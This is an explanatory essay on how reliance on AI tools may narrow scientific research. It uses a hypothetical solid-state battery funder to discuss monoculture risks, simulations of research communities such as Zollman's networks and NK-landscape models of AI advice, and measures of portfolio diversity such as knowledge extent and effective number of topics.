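# Preserving epistemic diversity as a safeguard against AI narrowing of research

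## What epistemic diversity is and how AI can narrow research

Epistemic diversity is variety in the questions, hypotheses, methods and evidence that a research community pursues. Philosophers of science have valued it for decades as a protection against collective error. Helen Longino argued in 1990 that a diverse community can expose blind spots that a lone reasoner would hardly notice, and Paul Feyerabend argued for letting rival theories coexist rather than quickly agreeing on one. Scientists now use AI systems, meaning language models and agents built on them, to read the literature, analyse data and suggest what to study next. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. When many researchers take advice from similar systems, each may do better work while the community tests fewer possibilities.

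A hypothetical funder of solid-state battery research spends $20 million a year on 40 projects of $500,000 each. These batteries replace the flammable liquid between a battery's electrodes with a solid electrolyte. The funder's staff used to draw up the research agenda, a ranked list of questions with money assigned to each, from workshops and researchers' letters, but they have begun to draft it with an AI system. For this funder, epistemic diversity is the variety among the 40 projects: how many kinds of electrolyte they cover, how many ways of measuring they use, and whether any of them study manufacture and ageing as well as how fast ions move. More variety is not always better, and simulations of research communities give some idea of when it helps, but the staff need to know which differences to count before they can judge how much variety they want.

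### What does not count as epistemic diversity

Epistemic diversity is closely related to demographic diversity. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, define demographic diversity as differences in race, class, gender, religion, age and the like. They distinguish it from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people think and approach a problem. Both describe people, whereas epistemic diversity describes the work. Demographic and epistemic diversity are loosely connected, since the topics scientists choose correlate with their race and gender, so a more mixed field tends to cover more topics. But a group can be demographically diverse without being epistemically diverse. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an abstract case in which three groups each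 hold several pieces of knowledge. A system that shows one piece from each group represents the groups equally but leaves out most of the knowledge. Similarly, the battery funder could choose grant holders from 40 countries and fund them all to study the same ceramic.

Ten answers from a language model can differ in every sentence and still contain only one idea. Because models produce so much varied wording, it is easier to mistake for epistemic diversity. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but when Kirsten and colleagues asked leading models for a proof ten times, they got Euclid's every time. Asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, Einstein most often. Kirsten and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of valid answers that appear at least once, and give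 no credit for noise or invented facts.

That measure needs some adjustment before a funder can use it. Nobody knows in advance which hypotheses about an electrolyte are valid, so a funder should use a weaker standard and count any hypothesis that a competent specialist would think worth testing. Coverage also describes only one system's answers, whereas the funder cares about what researchers then do. A system that suggests a narrow range of hypotheses does little harm if researchers ignore it. Even a broad range does little good if every laboratory picks the first hypothesis on the list.

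Disagreement is also a poor proxy for epistemic diversity. Two laboratories can argue for years over whether a ceramic conducts lithium ions as well as its discoverers claimed, but they are studying the same question with the same kind of measurement. A laboratory working on polymers and another working on sulfides may never contradict each other, yet they add more diversity to the research portfolio.

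### Monocultures, and why narrowing is hard to notice

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, argue that AI could create a *monoculture of knowing* in science, where one way of asking questions and judging answers crowds out the rest because it suits the available tool. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the field vulnerable to one disease. They point to a similar change that didn't involve AI. When social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires in which people report on themselves became more common than measures of what people do, because questionnaires are easy to put on a web page. This happened without anyone having to decide that behaviour mattered less.

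A *monoculture of knowers* forms when one standpoint displaces others. A standpoint is the perspective that comes with a person's social position, training and experience, and it influences which questions seem worth asking. Some researchers propose using AI systems in place of survey participants or peer reviewers. The outputs of these systems reflect the standpoints of their developers and those in the training data, but appear to have no standpoint.

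Messeri and Crockett's third idea is the most useful for anyone who has to judge a research programme. Under an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, researchers believe they are exploring all the testable hypotheses when they are exploring only the ones that AI tools can test. Suppose the old workshops gave the battery funder 60 candidate questions and the AI draft lists 300. The staff will feel that their view has widened, and it may have, but neither the length of the list nor asking them whether they feel constrained would show whether it has. Messeri and Crockett also argue that skill with the tools doesn't prevent this narrowing, because the tools make their users more productive, so AI-led work can outgrow other research even when everyone uses the tools competently.

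In their paper, they used the psychology of trust and the history of earlier tools to argue that narrowing would occur, but they did not measure it.

### How far AI already takes part in choosing research

The companies that build AI have published the most detailed accounts of who decides what in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

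Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a comparable measure the same month. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share of work that Claude led in February at under 1%. It also says that only at AL5 would an AI system identify the problem and work out what to do, and Anthropic places none of the work it measured at that level.

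Scientists seem to use AI less for ideas than for other work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, and *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the shares. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounts for 4.2% of sessions in the general Claude products and 2.1% in the coding tool, compared with 7.1% of researchers' working time. Data analysis accounts for 33.7% and 48.1% of sessions, respectively.

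So people still choose, at least by the companies' own counts of their own products. This should not reassure us much, because a share of sessions or text is a poor guide to influence. One short conversation about priorities can determine a year of experiments. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist who had early access to Anthropic's research assistant, told Mackenzie that its lists of possible next steps very often contain the top three he had in mind and a couple more he had not thought of. Two extra ideas widen one laboratory's choice. But if every laboratory in the field receives the same two, the field gains only those two, even though each laboratory believes it has gained ideas of its own.

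Epistemic diversity includes diversity of methods, so a community could keep complete control of its questions and still lose diversity by ending up with one way of answering them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), people doing engineering work supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 coding sessions, where people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

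### Five failures with different causes

"Monoculture" covers several processes that a funder has to treat separately.

*Convergence* is the drift of researchers to the same questions and methods because their AI systems give similar advice. The advice is similar partly because developers tune models towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers. On the materials-science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, by a score that discounts near-duplicates, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For batteries, they fear that different laboratories' AI systems will all suggest LLZO and NASICON, two families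 of ceramic electrolyte that already dominate the literature. This is an inference, since they did not run the test on electrolytes.

The strength of the effect also depends on the kind of model. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. Models that answer directly produced a narrow range of ideas, while "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, produced a wider range.

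A single good tool can cause *data pull*, even without agreement between systems. AI methods work best with plentiful data and a number to optimise, so research moves to problems that offer both. Bisht and colleagues connect this to the McNamara fallacy, which is measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. They also cite a study of 41 million papers in which AI adoption was associated with a smaller range of topics. In battery research, it is easy to measure ionic conductivity, which is how readily ions move through the electrolyte. It is harder to score whether the material survives contact with the electrode, whether a factory can make it and whether anyone can recycle it. Thirty of the funder's 40 projects could end up focusing on conductivity, even if every project were good on its own.

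*Shared error* affects the answers rather than the choice of questions. Several AI systems make the same mistake, and people take their agreement as confirmation. The systems have learned from much the same published record, which leaves out failed experiments and most practical laboratory knowledge. For instance, specialists know that some published conductivity values reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, but they seldom write this down. When the funder's staff ask three systems whether a compound deserves $500,000, all three repeat the inflated value, and the staff treat answers drawn from one source as three independent judgments. Developers can also pass errors on by training one model on another's output. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "student" model acquired a systematic tendency of its "teacher" from sequences of numbers alone, though the tendency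 wasn't visible in any single output.

A system may also make one line of inquiry less likely to be proposed, pursued or reported than comparable lines. This is *directional suppression*, and it can happen without anyone intending it. In Evans's study, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an effect does not exist, although human scientists do so more readily. A battery research agenda with this gap would include many projects to improve a popular coating but none to test whether the coating works. Design choices can also cause suppression. For example, a developer's rule against helping with explosives might make a system give less information about how lithium cells catch fire. Evans also found, across 39 million papers, that null claims fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but much else in science changed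 over those years, so the drop alone cannot show that AI caused it. Unlike convergence, suppression can leave the remaining ideas as varied as before, with one direction missing.

*Loss of expertise* is slower. People hand over a task, stop practising it, and after some years can neither do the research nor judge it without AI. OpenAI's account of its own laboratory contains an early sign of how this might begin. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped the sessions. The company presents this as a bottleneck removed, and it may well be right, but junior staff also have fewer occasions to watch an expert work out what went wrong. Nobody has reported measuring their skills, so the example shows only a changed habit. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports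 a related worry among critics that systems which generate and test hypotheses with little human help could displace the next generation of researchers.

In a battery laboratory, the skill at risk might be the ability to see when the curve from an electrical measurement has the wrong shape. Experienced people cannot fully put such knowledge into words, so a written archive will not replace them. Once they are gone, the funder can no longer tell a poor AI-drafted agenda from a good one, and the other four failures become harder to detect.

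Research can narrow without AI. In Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist argues that the deeper cause is a reward system in which roughly one grant application in ten succeeds and universities count papers, which pushes scientists toward safe projects that reliably yield publications. On this view, AI speeds up an existing habit. If so, a funder that banned AI from its agenda but kept its old selection rules would see less improvement than it hoped for.

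Because these failures have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A second laboratory that repeats the inflated conductivity measurement with a differently shaped sample will find the error, but not the fact that nobody funded recycling. Another company's model may not make the same mistake, but it too will work best where data are plentiful.

The funder can use four safeguards. Using several independently developed AI systems can reduce convergence and expose errors, to the extent that the systems make different errors. An AI-free channel funds people to propose, select or carry out research without AI at stated steps. This keeps people using their expertise and leaves room for questions that AI handles badly. Independent replication tests a result again with people, data, code and AI systems that do not share the original's likely sources of error. Adversarial review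 assigns people to find what an agenda omits or gets wrong, ideally before the funder commits the $20 million.

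## Deciding where diversity is worth its cost

Funding epistemic diversity means funding some work that looks second best on the current evidence. If sulfide electrolytes seem more promising than polymers, each of the battery funder's 40 grant holders has a good reason to choose sulfides, and every polymer project takes $500,000 away from the leading option. One reason to fund polymers anyway is that researchers mostly learn about an approach by working on it, so once everyone has left an approach, they get little new evidence that could persuade them to return.

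### How a community can lose the better option

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, illustrated the danger with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know well, and a new one that could be better or worse. Their initial probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

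By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts at 0.66, which is odds of about 1.94 to 1. Her own result lowers the odds to 1.29 to 1, a probability of about 0.56, so on that evidence alone she would continue. When she hears about her colleague's result, the odds drop to 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46, and she stops. The other three are now at 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and further work on the old one provides no evidence about it. The community has lost the better treatment even though every member reasoned correctly from all the evidence. The probability of two misleading results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

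Zollman turned this story into a simulation, adapting a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The new treatment works in 50.1% of cases and the old one in 50%. The simulated researchers know the old treatment's rate, but they know only that the new one's is either slightly above or slightly below 50%. They start with random beliefs about which it is. In each round, they try their preferred treatment 1,000 times, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A run ends when everyone is using the old treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

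He compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, the circle found the better treatment more often, but full sharing was much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links also tended to be slower and more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages a few people, while the rest keep testing. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to give it up in the next round.

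Disagreement helps only for a while. In a second simulation in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman gave some communities very strong initial beliefs. This stubbornness also protected the better option, and stubborn researchers did best when they shared everything. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that the goal is *transient diversity*, which lasts long enough for researchers to test the alternatives before the community settles on one.

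An AI system that every laboratory consults could have much the same effect as the laboratories sharing all their results, because a single discouraging result would reach all of them at once.

### Ulcers, and the division of labour

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers. Some nineteenth-century researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954, Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established in the 1980s that *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause. On Zollman's reading, Palmer's colleagues were reasonable to believe a large and careful study, but the field lost about 30 years because so many of them believed it.

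That account is now disputed. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their findings. Meanwhile, surgeons had begun to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and the operation seemed to work. Researchers were also considering stress, anatomy and inherited predispositions, so they never faced a simple choice between acid and bacteria. Radomski and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to find another historical case in which too much communication harmed research. The ulcer case still shows that a field can neglect a correct idea for decades. It doesn't show that the neglect came from sharing misleading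 chance results too widely, and only simulations support that mechanism.

A more general argument for diversity doesn't depend on bad luck. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher described the *division of cognitive labour*, the problem of getting some scientists to work on approaches they think less likely to succeed when the community would benefit from somebody doing so. Suppose, using invented numbers for the battery funder, that only one electrolyte family can work, with a 70% chance that it is sulfides and a 30% chance that it is polymers, and that each project on the right family has a 10% chance of finding a usable material. If all 40 projects study sulfides, the chance of success is 69%. If 30 study sulfides and 10 study polymers, it is 87%. After 30 sulfide projects, another would add only about 0.3 percentage points, while the first polymer project would add 3.

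Kitcher thought science already does some of this by giving the credit to whoever succeeds first. In the example, each of 40 sulfide projects has about a 1.7% chance of winning the credit, while a lone polymer project would have a 3% chance, so an ambitious researcher might switch to polymers. Zollman disliked relying on people to pursue ideas they believe are wrong. A funder can avoid this problem by giving the polymer grants to people who believe in polymers, if any remain.

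### How narrow the conditions are

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulation with a wider range of parameter values, and most of the advantage of sparse communication disappeared. With six researchers and a new treatment that worked in 51% of cases instead of 50.1%, the sparse network, a circle, was only about 2% more likely than full sharing to identify the better treatment. At 53% there was effectively no difference. In a community of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, the circle reached the right answer in every run and full sharing did so in 99.12% of runs, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

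Sparse communication helps in small groups that collect little data in each round and are choosing between nearly equal options. Changing the researchers' behaviour can reverse this result. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a 2015 simulation by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they believe to be worse. When they did so 5% of the time, the sparse circle network did better, but at 35%, full sharing did better. Full sharing also does better in simulations where some participants are trying to sway the others. A real community can't know in advance which of these situations it is in, because it is still trying to measure the difference between the options.

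Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against limiting communication. More researchers or larger experiments can make a community equally reliable without the delay, and researchers most need each other's data when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues still accept transient diversity as a goal, because it helps across many simulations. The battery funder's laboratories should therefore share their results freely, including failures, while some of them keep testing options that most of the field doubts.

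Individual researchers have little reason to pursue doubtful approaches, because they can learn from a colleague's experiment without risking their own careers on it. A funder can change this by reserving part of its budget for approaches that reviewers rank lower. Where reviewers disagree deeply, it can hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold, so that the safe and familiar ones don't win every time. The reserved grants should be long, because a laboratory that has bought equipment for polymers can't switch to sulfides and back as the evidence changes.

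The funder should also decide at the start what result would make it stop funding a reserved line of research. Supporting diverse approaches indefinitely means continuing to fund those that have failed, and interested parties can exploit that diversity. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on the role of smoking in lung disease.

### Whether diversity beats ability

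In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that a theorem that advocates of diversity often cite shows much less than its slogan suggests. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published the theorem in 2004 with the slogan "diversity trumps ability". If this stronger claim were true in general, a funder could choose variety over quality and expect better results.

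Hong and Page model a collection of problem solvers searching a set of possible solutions for the one with the highest value. Each solver is a fixed procedure that takes any starting solution and returns one at least as good, and running it again on its own result brings no further improvement. They assume that every procedure can get stuck short of the best solution, that some other procedure can make progress from wherever one gets stuck, and that a single procedure has the best average result. They prove that a large enough group of solvers picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers, provided that the best are chosen from a much larger pool.

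Thompson explains the proof with a die whose faces stand for six different solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, and such a group always reaches the best solution. Choosing the fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws instead produces fifty copies of the same solver, which get stuck where a single copy would. Thompson points out that the published version also needs an extra assumption, that no two solutions have equal value. She argues that once this is added, the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions.

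Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment in which ten solvers picked at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result. But when she chose groups whose members were as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the success to randomness, which often improves search procedures, and denied that diversity played any part. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem against her. It dismisses her objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her discussion of randomisation is valuable.

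Even a valid theorem of this kind is about identical copies of one procedure. Fifty good electrochemists differ from each other, so the theorem gives a funder no reason to prefer weaker applicants. The theorem fits AI systems somewhat better. Bisht and colleagues found that a single model's hypotheses overlap heavily, so consulting more copies of the best system adds little, but a worse system wouldn't necessarily add more.

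### A simulation in which researchers ask an AI system

Unlike the work discussed so far, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates an AI system that gives advice. The simulation uses an NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin developed for biology in the 1980s.

N is the number of yes-or-no decisions in a research strategy. In this simulation it is 20, which gives just over a million possible strategies. For a battery laboratory, the decisions could include whether to use a sulfide, press the powder hot or coat the electrode. Each decision contributes a score, and the quality of the strategy is the average of the 20 scores. K is the number of other decisions that affect each score. If K were 0, a laboratory could find the best strategy by settling each decision separately. In the main results K is 9, so a coating that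 helps with one electrolyte may do harm with another.

The name comes from picturing each combination as a place on a map, with its quality as the height. When K is high, the land has many peaks. A laboratory that changes one decision at a time and keeps only improvements will climb the nearest peak and stop there, because changing any one decision from there lowers quality. There may be a much higher peak that it could reach only by changing several decisions at once.

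The AI system can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions. How useful its advice is depends on *modularity*, the share of dependencies that stay within each half. With K at 9, each decision's score depends on that decision and nine others. At a modularity of 0.8, on average eight of those ten are in the same half and two are in the other. At 1, the two halves are separate problems.

Each community has 100 researchers, each of whom can change 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions without help, depending on the setting. In each round, a researcher has a small chance (10% in the main results) of looking at her neighbours' strategies and copying the best one in full if it beats her own. Otherwise she either asks the AI system or tries changing one decision within her own expertise. She keeps a change only if it improves her strategy, and a failed attempt uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting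 1,000 times and compared the communities with otherwise identical ones that had no AI.

They began with uniform advice, where the system recommends to everyone the ten AI-related choices of the most successful researcher in the community. This reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by the number of decisions on which two researchers differed over the course of a run. At a modularity of 0.8 or more, communities that made low to moderate use of the advice still finished with better strategies than communities without AI. At 0.7 or less, the advice brought negligible gains at best, and heavy use did harm. Diversity fell further on the separable problems, where the advice helped, than on the tangled ones. A fall in diversity therefore doesn't by itself show that research has suffered. When the best practice in one half works regardless of what a laboratory does in the other, convergence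 just spreads a good idea quickly.

The harm came about in two ways. Everyone could copy the current leader too soon and get stuck on the leader's peak. On tangled problems, the leader's choices often didn't suit the researcher who received them, so she rejected them and wasted a round she could have used to explore. Uniform advice improved results in the first tenth of the rounds whether researchers could handle 5 decisions or 15. By the end, those who could handle 5 kept a small gain, but for the more capable researchers, who could handle 15, the gain had often become a loss. A funder that judged an AI system after its first year could easily approve one that would later leave its best laboratories worse off.

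### Varying the advice or fitting it to the researcher

Two changes to the design might prevent this. The first is randomised advice, in which the system picks someone at random from the top tenth of researchers and recommends that person's choices. On highly separable problems, this preserved the benefits even under heavy use. On tangled problems, it failed in the same way as uniform advice, because the recommendations were more varied but still unsuitable.

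Personalised advice is based on the researcher's whole strategy and recommends the one change, among the ten decisions the system covers, that would improve it most. This helped across a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it also maintained diversity or slightly increased it, because researchers in different positions received different suggestions. To check that the benefit came from fitting advice to the researcher, Fazelpour and colleagues tested a version that copies all ten of a colleague's choices, as uniform advice does, but selects the colleague whose choices would work best for the person asking. This version also did substantially better than uniform advice.

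Personalised advice helped least on fully separable problems, where randomised advice did slightly better. Always taking the best next step can leave researchers stuck on a solution that is better only than similar ones, and on these problems they learn nothing about the other half of the decisions by working on the half that AI can advise on. Personalised advice did better when it could recommend two changes at once. Communities also did better when their researchers concentrated their own expertise on the decisions that AI could not help with. For the battery funder, better AI for predicting conductivity would therefore be a reason to hire people who know about manufacture and ageing.

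With every kind of advice, performance rose with use up to a point and then declined. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest *query budgets*, or limits on how often researchers consult a uniform system. A funder could, for instance, allow a laboratory to use the shared system to choose only some of its experiments. The simulation can't establish the right limit for a real laboratory.

Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge a number of idealisations, several of which make AI look better. The personalised system has complete information about a researcher's strategy and predicts the effect of each change perfectly. A version that sometimes erred did only slightly worse, but real systems would have to work from incomplete notes, and much of what a laboratory does is never written down. Simulated researchers also recognise bad advice immediately, so they lose only one round to it. A real laboratory might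 follow a plausible suggestion for two years before discovering the problem. The simulated researchers have no prior opinions for a personalised system to reinforce, don't compete for credit, and all have equal access to AI. The boundary between what AI can and cannot help with is also fixed.

For these reasons, a funder should use only the direction of the results, which is that common advice does most harm where the right choice depends on circumstances the adviser ignores. It shouldn't treat 0.8 as a threshold for batteries, where nobody has measured modularity, or assume that a language model becomes "personalised" in this sense when someone pastes in a description of their laboratory.

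### What to ask before paying for diversity

Suppose the funder has two problems on its agenda: finding the best heating schedule for a ceramic that several factories already make, and deciding which family of electrolytes to develop over the next decade.

The staff should start by asking whether the problem splits into parts. They could have specialists list the main decisions and say which other decisions would change their answer to each. If a good heating schedule works for nearly every factory, uniform advice and rapid convergence will probably help. But the choice of electrolyte depends on the electrode, the factory and the recycling process, which makes shared advice much riskier. Specialists may disagree about where to divide the problem, and Fazelpour and colleagues point out that a field partly creates separability through standards and common protocols. The funder might find it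 cheaper to pay for a standard than for ten extra approaches.

It also matters whether a wrong choice can be reversed. In Zollman's example, the loss was permanent because work on the old treatment could never reveal that the new one was better. A factory can go back to last month's heating schedule in a day. But if the funder drops polymers, laboratories will sell the equipment and students will train in something else, and results on sulfides won't show that this was a mistake. Keeping even two or three polymer projects would continue to produce evidence and retain people who could expand the work.

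Less intuitively, the most capable communities have the most to lose from common advice. If the funder's laboratories already cover most of the relevant skills between them, the funder should protect their independent exploration and distrust early gains from AI. If they are all weak in, say, the chemistry of the contact between electrolyte and electrode, common advice may fill a gap that they could not fill themselves.

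Urgency counts against diversity, since it takes time to test alternatives. A manufacturer that needs a heating schedule by March should accept a good one and stop searching. The electrolyte decision can wait several years, so the funder can support rival families and set a date for narrowing them down. The hardest case is a tangled problem with an early deadline. The funder should then spend its money on larger experiments and more parallel teams that share all their results, because that can improve reliability without the long delay caused by limiting communication between teams.

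## Measuring whether research is narrowing

Once the battery funder has decided that its choice of electrolyte needs rival approaches, it has to notice if it starts to lose them. Even with only 40 projects, the result depends on what the staff count, what they compare it with and what they accept as a different approach. A careless choice can make research appear to narrow when it hasn't, or hide real narrowing.

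### Choosing what to count and what to compare it with

The staff could measure narrowing in the hypotheses in the AI-drafted agenda, the applications, the funded projects or the published papers. One of these can narrow without the others. If the applications cover as many topics as before but the funded projects cover fewer, the narrowing comes from the funder's selection, and persuading laboratories to use AI less won't help. If the applications also cover fewer topics, the cause lies with the applicants or with the agenda they are answering. The funder should keep its rejected applications so that it can compare all the applications with the projects it funded. Papers are easy to collect for a whole field, but they come out years after the decisions behind them, so a funder that relied on them might learn only in 2030 that its 2027 agenda was too narrow.

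A figure for a single year needs a baseline, such as the funder's own record from before its staff and applicants used AI. Research also narrows for other reasons, such as competition for grants, so the funder needs a second group that went through the same years without the AI-drafted agenda. Suppose a neighbouring programme still writes its agenda from workshops. Over three years, the number of electrolyte families among its applications falls from 12 to 9, while the battery funder's falls from 12 to 7. The funder has lost five families, but it would probably have lost three without the AI-drafted agenda. This estimate is less reliable if the two programmes differ in other ways. If one group has more applications, the staff can compare equal random samples from each, because 200 applications will nearly always cover more topics than 100.

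### Three measures of variety

Researchers who compare thousands of texts usually start from *text embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Each list gives its text a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two abstracts on sulfide conductivity would lie close together and one on recycling would lie farther away.

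The *mean pairwise distance* is the average distance between all pairs of texts. Forty texts make 780 pairs. Many researchers use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the lists of numbers that represent two texts. It is 0 when the lists point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

*Knowledge extent* is the distance from the centre of a collection to its most distant text. The centre, or centroid, is the average of the texts' positions, c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, so knowledge extent is the largest straight-line distance ‖xᵢ − c‖ between any text i and the centroid.

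The *effective number of topics* can be calculated without a map, but someone has to sort the projects into topics first. If pᵢ is the share of projects in topic i, the Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is eᴴ. This is the number of equally popular topics that would give the same entropy.

Suppose the funder has ten topics with 4 projects each. Every share is 0.1, so H = ln 10 and the effective number of topics is 10. Some years later, one topic has 22 projects and the other nine have 2 each. The large topic contributes 0.55 × 0.598 = 0.329 to the entropy, and the small ones contribute 9 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 1.348. The total is 1.677, so the effective number has fallen to about 5.3, even though a simple count of topics would still give ten.

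Three invented portfolios show that each measure can mislead. Each project in them sits at a point on a line from 0 to 10, and projects at the same point share a topic.

| Portfolio of 40 projects | Mean pairwise distance | Knowledge extent | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 at 0 and one at 10 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 1.1 |
| 20 at 0 and 20 at 10 | 5.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 at each of ten evenly spaced points | 3.8 | 5 | 10 |

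The near-monoculture is the broadest portfolio by knowledge extent, because a single outlier determines the result. Mean pairwise distance is higher for two distant camps than for ten topics spread across the whole line. The effective number puts the portfolios in a sensible order here, but it treats all topics as equally different, so ten variants of one ceramic would count as much as ten families of electrolyte. It also depends on the labels, so staff who split "sulfides" into six topics would raise the number without changing any research.

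The funder should therefore compute at least two of these measures and, when the results differ, examine the projects responsible. It should use the same topic list and embedding model every year, and recompute the earlier years if it changes either. Some of the change from year to year will be due to chance. If 40 grants were spread at random across ten equally likely topics, the effective number would average about 9 and usually lie between 8 and 9.6. A fall from 9.4 to 8.6 in one year is therefore weak evidence of narrowing, while a fall to 5.3 is hard to attribute to chance.

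Whether AI appears to make science more or less original can depend on the measure. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) compares AI and non-AI publications in a sample of 1.1 million. Almost 22% of the AI publications were in the top tenth for recombinant novelty (new combinations of existing knowledge), compared with under 10% of the others. But the non-AI publications were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase.

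### Data pull in published research

The study of 41 million papers that Bisht and colleagues cite is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a language model to recognise the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract, then applied it to 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

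Hao and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers in each field, computed the knowledge extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the roughly 200 subfields. The AI papers also had lower entropy, so they were more concentrated on a few core problems.

Hao and colleagues also measured *follow-on engagement*, which is how often papers that cite the same original work cite each other. Ten papers citing one original have 45 possible citations among them, and engagement is the share that exist. It was 22% lower for AI papers, so if nine of the 45 would normally exist, about seven would exist for an AI paper. They interpret this as researchers crowding around a popular result without building on each other's work.

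To find out why AI papers cluster, the researchers looked at what distinguishes the topics where scientists adopt AI. Adoption was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relationship with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. This is the most direct evidence of data pull. James Evans, one of the study's authors, describes a feedback loop in ERR Novaator's *Uuring*, a report from Estonia's public broadcaster. Popular problems lead researchers to build large data sets, which make AI easy to use, and that attracts more researchers to the same problems.

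Individual scientists have good reason to go along with this narrowing. In the *Nature* study, those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. A battery scientist who switched from recycling to conductivity could be making a sensible career decision, even if enough people were already working on conductivity.

### What the comparison leaves open

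The 4.63% is a reduction in the distance, in embedding space, from the centroid of a sample of papers to its most remote paper. The paper's abstract describes this as a shrinking of the volume of topics that scientists study, and ERR Novaator reported that AI papers covered 4.6% fewer fields, but the figure is not a count of topics that disappeared.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so they also did not measure whether science as a whole was becoming narrower. A field that gains a tight cluster of AI papers loses variety only if those papers displace other work. It is uncertain whether this happens across a whole field, because the number of papers keeps growing. Displacement is more certain when a funder has a fixed budget for 40 projects, since each extra conductivity project takes the place of something else.

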